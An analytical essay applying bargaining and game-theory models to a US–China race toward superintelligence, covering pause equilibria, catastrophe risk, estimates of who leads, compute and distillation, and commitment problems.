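With those figures, the result depends on what each side regards as already its own. If the odds are even and each side thinks of half the total as its own, each would settle for about 3,830 units, leaving a surplus of 2,330. But suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning and regards 9,000 units as its due, while China still regards 5,000 as its share. Washington would then see an even split as a loss of 4,000 units and would gamble to avoid it, so it would want at least 8,754. China, facing a loss whatever it does, would want 813 instead of the 2.5 it would accept with logarithmic utility. The surplus would be about 430, compared with 6,016 under logarithmic utility. A government that has grown used to leading may therefore be much harder to persuade than one that is merely ahead.

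The best reply is that subjugation isn't an ordinary loss, and the students in those experiments weren't risking anything comparable. Patell and Guest think that a government that feared a rival's AI advantage would threaten its survival might risk even nuclear war to prevent that advantage. Taking that risk would be a gamble, as prospect theory would predict, but it also suggests how much a state would give up for guaranteed survival. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have sought the ability to win a nuclear war. Patell and Guest use this precedent to argue that a leading state can restrain itself for its own benefit.

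The laggard has the most reason to fear subjugation, but the leader's risk aversion creates most of the surplus. The laggard's fear can also endanger the leader by prompting a preventive attack. If a leader with a 90% chance of winning also faced a 10% chance of an attack that left it with 1 unit, its overall chance of winning would drop to 81%. With logarithmic utility, the least it would accept would fall from 3,981 units to about 1,740. Analysts disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is, and a government that dismissed the danger would see no reason to accept less.

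## How does a shared risk of catastrophe change the leader's choice?

The leader could lose the benefits of winning to a preventive attack or to a disaster caused by the AI itself. For instance, the winner might build a system that nobody could control, which could ruin both sides. If racing makes such a disaster more likely, even a leader that is almost sure to beat its rival has a reason to want an agreement.

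The logarithmic model gives a sense of how strong this reason is. With a 99% chance of winning, the United States wanted at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units, which left a surplus of only 879. Suppose now that a race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with 1 unit, and that a deal would prevent this. The expected utility of racing for the United States drops to:

0.9 × 0.99 × 4 = 3.564

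The United States would therefore accept as few as 10^3.564, or about 3,664, units. China would still accept about 1 unit, so the surplus rises to about 6,300. The United States would accept an equal split if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 7%.

This argument holds even if the rivals are not risk-averse. Rivals who value every unit equally would still lose about 1,000 units on average from a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they could divide whatever they saved by avoiding it.

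The shared risk increases the surplus only if the deal makes the catastrophe less likely. If the deal only halved the risk to 5%, the surplus would be about 4,350, and if it left the risk at 10%, the surplus would be 879 again. Inspectors might do little for safety if they only reported on each side's progress, but they could do a lot if they had the power to stop dangerous training runs.

### Racing, pausing and the cost of losing control

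In that calculation, a catastrophe is no worse for a country than losing the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be much worse. In their model, which develops an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work. The model has five main quantities:

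- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both sides. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.
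- Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

If both sides race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

When Δ and σ are both 0.1, the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the laggard has a 27% chance. A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed, which raises the leader's chance to 92% if the leader is the one racing, or the laggard's to 62% if the laggard is.

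Each side will keep a mutual pause only if racing alone would be worth no more to it. Take W = 1. The leader gets 0.73 from a mutual pause and 0.92 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing alone, and these are equal when C is about 0.39. The laggard compares 0.27 with 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which gives about 2.79. So the leader will keep the pause even if it thinks a catastrophe would be less than half as bad as winning is good, while the laggard has to think it would be nearly three times as bad. The general condition is:

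C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1

Here the rival's chance is the one it has when both sides make the same choice. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1

This is about 4.31 for the leader and 13.42 for the laggard. Together, the four thresholds determine which outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues name these outcomes.

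| Outcome | What the two sides do | Range of C at a gap of 0.1 | Range of C at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 2.79 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 2.79 to 4.31 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 4.31 | Above 3.56 |

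Subversion appears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. The leader is then so likely to win that it prefers to be safe even if the laggard races, so the laggard races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with rivals who are nearly level. But by their own formulas, the cost at which a mutual pause first becomes stable is lowest, about 1.59, when the two are exactly level. As the gap grows, a pause becomes easier for the leader to keep and harder for the laggard. An agreement that depends on both sides' goodwill is therefore easiest to reach early, as it was in the insurance model.

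The laggard's threshold also depends on the loser's payoff and on σ. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, the threshold would fall from 2.79 to 1.65. Doubling σ to 0.2 would lower it to 1.19, because extra speed would give less of an advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so it works more like luck in the race.

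In the model, both sides also know exactly how large the lead is. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about its size would make a mutual pause easier, but they leave that question to future work. Real governments don't know the size of the lead, so the model can't yet predict how they would behave.

### Why the leader resists one deal and the laggard another

In the insurance model, the leader was more reluctant to agree because the deal replaced the race with fixed shares. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause doesn't change the odds of winning. The leader still has a 73% chance and gives up only the additional 19 percentage points it could gain by racing alone, while the laggard gives up 35. A leader that races alone is also more likely to cause the catastrophe than a laggard that does so, at about 14% compared with 9%, because it is more likely to be the one that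 finishes.

The leader's attitude changes again if a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives such a halt a value of 0 for both sides. A state that builds alone is then certain to get there first, so the only question is whether its AI will be safe. It should hold back if the chance of doom is above:

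(value of winning) / (value of winning + cost of doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. It is the same for both sides, but a leader may not want the halt to begin with. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. Then it prefers a race to a halt if the chance of doom is below about 8%, because the halt would deny it a prize it expects to win.

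A leader should therefore prefer an agreement that slows both sides and preserves its lead, and a laggard should prefer one that shares the prize. One agreement could do both. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with the gap at 0.1, W = 1 and C = 1.5, the laggard would break a simple pause. But if both sides kept the pause and the eventual winner then gave the loser 30% of the prize, neither could do better by racing. With the right share, a pause could hold at any C above about 1.36, whereas a simple pause needs a C above about 2.79. The share is a form of insurance, so the agreement would again need a way to make the winner pay.

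All these thresholds measure the temptation to break a pause that nobody enforces. If the pause were fully binding, both sides would prefer it to a race at any positive C, because it would remove the risk and leave their odds unchanged. At C = 1, for example, the laggard's payoff is 0.08 from a mutual race, 0.27 from a mutual pause and 0.44 from cheating on the pause. The laggard would therefore gain from signing a binding agreement, even though it would break a voluntary one.

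The same race is worth 0.47 to the leader, so it should accept a binding pause even if the pause reduced its chance of winning from 73% to 50%. This is a strong argument for the leader to seek binding oversight, mainly to hold the laggard to its promise. But the model leaves out two drawbacks of a real pause, which would delay the benefits of AI and probably not remove all the danger.

One experiment weakly supports the idea that developers who are behind are more tempted to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind chose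 Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

However, Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their planned hypotheses. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so no player could ruin both sides. They found stronger evidence that players tended to choose Unsafe when their opponent just had, which resembles the Trust outcome.

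### When rivals can change speed

States and companies choose repeatedly between racing and pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a constant rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

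The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can instead pace themselves. The leader then pauses once it gets too far beyond what is safe, and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The follower keeps racing, which adds no danger as long as it stays behind. A leader in this model may let its lead shrink even without an agreement, because staying in front isn't worth the risk.

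In the simplest version, where the danger is constant whenever capabilities exceed the safe level, two level firms do better by pacing than by racing forever if:

(yearly rate of disaster) > (1 − speed of safety research) × (yearly profit growth when both race)

For example, if safety research moves at half of full racing speed and racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, pacing is better than racing when the rate of disaster is above 10% a year.

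At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, so the firms need some way to settle on pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Even mutual inspection would help by letting the rival respond sooner.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

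*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. People who think an agreement is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that saw the project coming might attack it. AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every army would leave little time to learn how to control it. And the few people in charge of the winning project could overpower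 the rest of their own country.

In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspection could give it enough confidence to do so.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show that either game is possible. Two identical countries try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each develops it either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated, riskier one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline pace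 has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the expected loss from accelerating is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. If it is more than 16, each holds back if it expects the other to, as in a trust dilemma.

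The main disagreement is therefore about how large the danger is compared with the prize. A race is bad for everyone in both games, so showing this doesn't settle the disagreement. Katzke and Futerman's argument also requires that a state prefer mutual restraint to building superintelligence while its rival holds back. Two of the dangers they describe support this, since a state that builds alone could still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack.

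They also describe a case in which a rational state would still develop superintelligence. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will develop it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. So the United States goes ahead, even though this puts humanity at risk. Oversight that brought the chance of Chinese development below 10% would reverse this choice.

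In the RAND model, a race remains possible however great the harm from a catastrophe would be. If either country accelerates, both suffer that harm, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains nothing by being careful. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone might still win and avoid the catastrophe, so if the harm is great enough, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The RAND assumption is probably more realistic if the loser of the race could still finish a dangerous system of its own. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their model.

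Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until then. Suppose c is 10 in the example above, so that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable only if it earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, mutual restraint has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

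*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, reaches a compatible conclusion about the United States and China. It finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

### Doubts about the risk and about who decides

Nobody knows whether the risk is 15%. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys with differing results. Median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5%, while an earlier survey found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. With a 5% risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the laggard's threshold rises from 2.79 to 4.75 and the leader's from 0.39 to 1.12. Katzke and Futerman take no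 position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that the danger outweighs the prize.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss Fearon's doubts about superintelligence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If so, the winner's advantage is smaller than supporters of a race assume, which makes a mutual pause easier.

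Leaders might also accept the risk knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 when W = 1, and a laggard that thinks this way will break any voluntary pause. A confident leader could agree with the slogan and still want a deal, because it expects to win and a catastrophe would prevent that victory.

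One commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* objects that the benefit of winning might be larger than the harm of doom, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. If the benefit were twice as large as the harm, a state would hold back only if the chance of doom were above 67%. The commenter also points out that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death, which gives that leader a personal reason to hurry.

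This objection also undermines the assumption that a state is a single actor with one set of interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct what their companies do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also competes at home to stay in power, which can lead it to choose policies that harm the country in the long run. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger to a democracy could appeal to the people who expect to hold that power.

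A leading company may count only part of the damage from a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also took the harm to society into account. A company could therefore reject oversight that its own government would be wise to accept, and then lobby that government to reject it too. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which can gain from policies that favour competition.

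## How well can anyone tell who is ahead and for how long?

The calculations so far treated the leader's chance of winning as a known number. A real government or company has to estimate that chance from test scores, chip counts and whatever it can learn about its rivals' secret work. Most estimates published in 2026 put the United States ahead of China, but the estimated lead ranges from almost nothing to about nine months.

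### What test scores show

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China seems to have gained ground on this index.

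Some other measurements show a smaller gap, and some a larger one. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which is near parity. An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May 2026 prompted an online discussion headed *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months.

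Some of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units, test points or months. If the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, a Chinese model can be only a few points behind but most of a year late. The choice of tests matters too. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi-K3 model in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so evaluators also use private ones. But one participant in the online discussion pointed out that a sceptic could describe the government's result as American models doing best on tests that only the American government can run.

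Even a single index has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an error range of 141.0 to 147.2. The bottom of that range matches OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and the top falls between OpenAI's o3, from April, and xAI's Grok 4, from July. So the model could have been five to ten months behind.

The gaps between the top American companies are smaller than the margin of error. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, with overlapping error ranges. The order also depends on release timing, since a company falls further behind each month it releases nothing and may take the lead the day it releases a new model.

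An error of a few months could change what a leader would accept. As an illustration, suppose that a lead of Δ months gives the United States this chance of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/4))

This is the curve that Roussel and colleagues used, with an invented figure of four months for the role of luck. A five-month lead would then mean a 78% chance and a ten-month lead a 92% chance. In the logarithmic model, the United States would settle for about 1,290 of the 10,000 units if it thought it was five months ahead, but want about 4,970 if it thought it was ten.

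### Models that nobody outside can test

Public indices date a model from its release, but developers may use their best models privately for months beforehand. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During those months, anyone who compared released models would have underrated Anthropic. Writing about a later delay that Anthropic announced, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check such dates.

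ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate of the US lead over China, because Chinese developers tend to release their models sooner than US developers do. The extra two months are a personal estimate, which would be wrong if a Chinese developer had made a secret breakthrough.

Unreleased models also affect how fast the frontier appears to move. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

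Readers can't fully check METR's estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had that evidence, remained very unsure how to interpret it.

### Why computing power is a poor guide

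Chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure, and the draft treaty described earlier sets its limits in FLOP. But the amount of computation in a training run is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used. An inspector who looked only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed these models.

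In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in early 2025 after about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, while xAI's Grok 3 scored 138.7 after nearly ninety times as much. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, so the comparison mostly shows how much a better training method can raise scores.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. Pachocki had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

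| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its minimum capabilities but not its maximum.

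A developer's total computing capacity is probably a better guide to how it will do in future than the size of any one training run, because the developer also needs chips for experiments and for running AI agents. By that measure, the American advantage looks much larger than a seven-month lead would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

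### What could close the gap

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing power would predict, and copying may explain much of the difference. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. On past trends, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

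The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch AI's figure of seven, but the match is only partly reassuring because IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps and relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader is worth more than 6.5 months, since Chinese labs can also wait to see which American methods work and buy the same training data later for much less.

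The copying is extensive. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But customers who use a model to write software still have to see the code and the commands it runs, and copiers can train on those.

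If the defences work, the American lead could grow without anyone in the United States speeding up. But a rival that stole the finished model would close most of the gap at once, though it would still need chips to run the model widely and to build the next one.

New chips would help China more slowly. If the lead depends on the ratio of computing power as IFP's figures suggest, each doubling of China's relative capacity shortens it by the same number of months. Reducing China's disadvantage from 16-fold to 8-fold would cut the lead from 13 months to just under 10.

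### What could widen it

The leader could get further ahead if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. METR attributes most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic to this use of AI, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

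A lead measured in calendar months can understate this kind of widening. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead when AI doubles its pace of progress, while the laggard continues at the old pace. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the laggard makes 12 months' worth, so the gap grows from 7 months of old-pace progress to 19. But the leader reached the laggard's new level only 9.5 months earlier, so an index that counts calendar months would show the lead growing from 7 to 9.5.

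Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give a more concrete sense of how much a month's lead matters. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes with 50% success. They found that horizons on their mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a developer seven months ahead has a model that can handle tasks nearly four times as long as its rival's can. If horizons doubled half as fast, the tasks would be only about twice as long.

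A developer that is behind can automate its research too. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. CNAS worries that distillation will give Chinese developers models good enough to start speeding up their own research just as this becomes possible.

Forecasters disagree about how far automated research could go without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers algorithms that help a lot only in very large training runs. In a made-up example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times at 10²⁵. If past progress came partly from using such designs in bigger runs, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly than one would predict from the past. Davidson thinks the effect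 is small, but his view depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Recent forecasts give neither side much reason for confidence. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If people this well informed can fail to predict a doubling of pace inside one company, a government probably can't predict how long its country's lead will last.

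### Would it help to know more?

Better information could bring rivals' estimates of the odds closer together, reducing the mutual optimism that can block a deal. It could also make an unregulated race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how in a 2016 model, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later generalised.

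Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster gives both sides 0, and a state whose rival succeeds gets 1 − η, where η is the level of enmity. At η = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

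Armstrong and colleagues assume that the state with the higher performance always wins. If both capabilities are public, the laggard is willing to cut its safety to 1 − η times the leader's. Below that, it would do better to let the leader win. To stay in front, the leader can choose at most Δ more safety than the laggard, where Δ is its lead in capability. Together, these two conditions give:

leader's safety = Δ / η, up to a maximum of 1

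With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If its lead is only 0.09, the chance rises to 90%. Two states that discover they are nearly level will therefore cut almost all their precautions.

If each state knows only its own capability, it can't react to a close rival in this way. A state with high capability assumes it is probably ahead and takes more care, so most of the danger comes from races in which both states are weak. For example, if μ is 3 and η is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 30% when both capabilities are public and 15% when each state knows only its own. If the states don't even know their own capabilities, neither cuts safety at all and the chance of disaster is zero.

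Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their version, state 1's chance of winning depends on how far its performance, k₁, exceeds its rival's, k₂:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. When it is very large, a tiny edge guarantees victory, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When it is small, luck matters more and cutting safety gains little. For two states that know they are exactly level, the formula for safety becomes:

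safety = 2 / (mη), up to a maximum of 1

With η at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89% if m is 20 and 63% if m is 6. If m is 2, both states choose full safety.

In a less decisive race, public knowledge therefore does less harm when states are close, and it still lets states that are far apart see that they have little reason to compete. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6. They also find that, whatever the states know, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. That seems likely with AI, since a losing project would still have powerful systems.

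The paper's historical examples fit its model, though they were chosen to illustrate it. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were far behind but didn't know the real numbers, and they built faster. By 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Public information might have prevented much of that build-up. But the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they had a close rival and set off the space race.

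Nobody has measured m for AI. Kaplan's figures suggest that new training methods can matter more than computing power, which leaves room for luck. Automated research could make the race more decisive by turning a small head start into a large one. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar change in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the Americans spent heavily to speed up the work. If AI follows the same path, rivals can share information about their capabilities more safely now than later.

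Both models are about knowing how far ahead a rival is. Information about how the rival got ahead is riskier to share, because competitors can use it. OpenAI published its pretraining losses even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic withheld the causes of its acceleration from METR's public report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing them could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

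In both models, the states also choose how careful to be. Mutual inspection would not change that, so it could lead close rivals in a decisive race to take less care, which it was supposed to prevent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, seeing a rival's progress sooner makes restraint easier, because the firms can respond to each other over time. An agreement that also set an enforceable minimum level of safety would let rivals see how close they were but stop them from racing more dangerously in response.

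## Why might an agreement break down when the lead shifts?

Fearon also identified the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Better information would not solve this problem. No court can hold the United States and China to a deal, so each has to consider what the other will want once the lead has changed.

Suppose two states share something worth 1 unit a year, such as influence over how AI develops. Each values a unit next year at 0.9 units today, which makes the whole stream worth 10. Either state can end the arrangement by starting a war or an all-out race. Either kind of fight costs each side 1 unit and gives the winner everything from then on. At even odds, fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each state, so both prefer an even split worth 5.

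Now suppose both states know that the leader's chance of winning a fight will rise to 80% next year and stay there. Fighting will then be worth 8 − 1 = 7 to the leader, so it will no longer settle for 5. This year, the leader can offer the laggard at most the whole unit. After that, it can't credibly promise to keep less than 7 of the 10 units, so the laggard can count on at most 3, worth 2.7 today. The laggard would get at most 3.7 in total from a deal but 4 from fighting now, so it fights. Both states end up with 4, although an even split would have given each of them 5.

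Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general test for this kind of breakdown. Let V be the total value, let L and K be what fighting is worth today to the leader and the laggard, and let L′ be what it will be worth to the leader next year. With the same 0.9 discount, no deal can hold if:

0.9 × L′ − L > V − (L + K)

The left side measures how much power is about to shift, and the right side is the surplus. In the example, the shift is 2.3 and the surplus is 2.

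The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. If the leader's chance rose to 65% next year and 80% the year after, the leader could let the laggard have everything for two years and 3 units after that. That offer would be worth about 4.3 today, so the laggard would have no reason to fight. A lead that grows slowly is therefore less dangerous to an agreement than one that grows by the same amount in a few months, as it might if AI automates AI research. These figures are for risk-neutral states, and an agreement between risk-averse states could survive a bigger shift because they have more surplus.

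Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise never to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. But nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

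A declining state in this position may fight even if it never expects an attack, because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later. It doesn't help if both sides agree about the odds, since the declining state fights partly because it agrees that it is falling behind.

Control of a superintelligence may also be impossible to divide. Powell argues that this is the same commitment problem. Rivals could avoid the damage of a fight by drawing lots for an indivisible prize, with each side's odds in the draw matching its chance of winning the fight. But whoever lost the draw could still choose to fight.

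### When the agreement itself shifts the balance

In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to demand more. This led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

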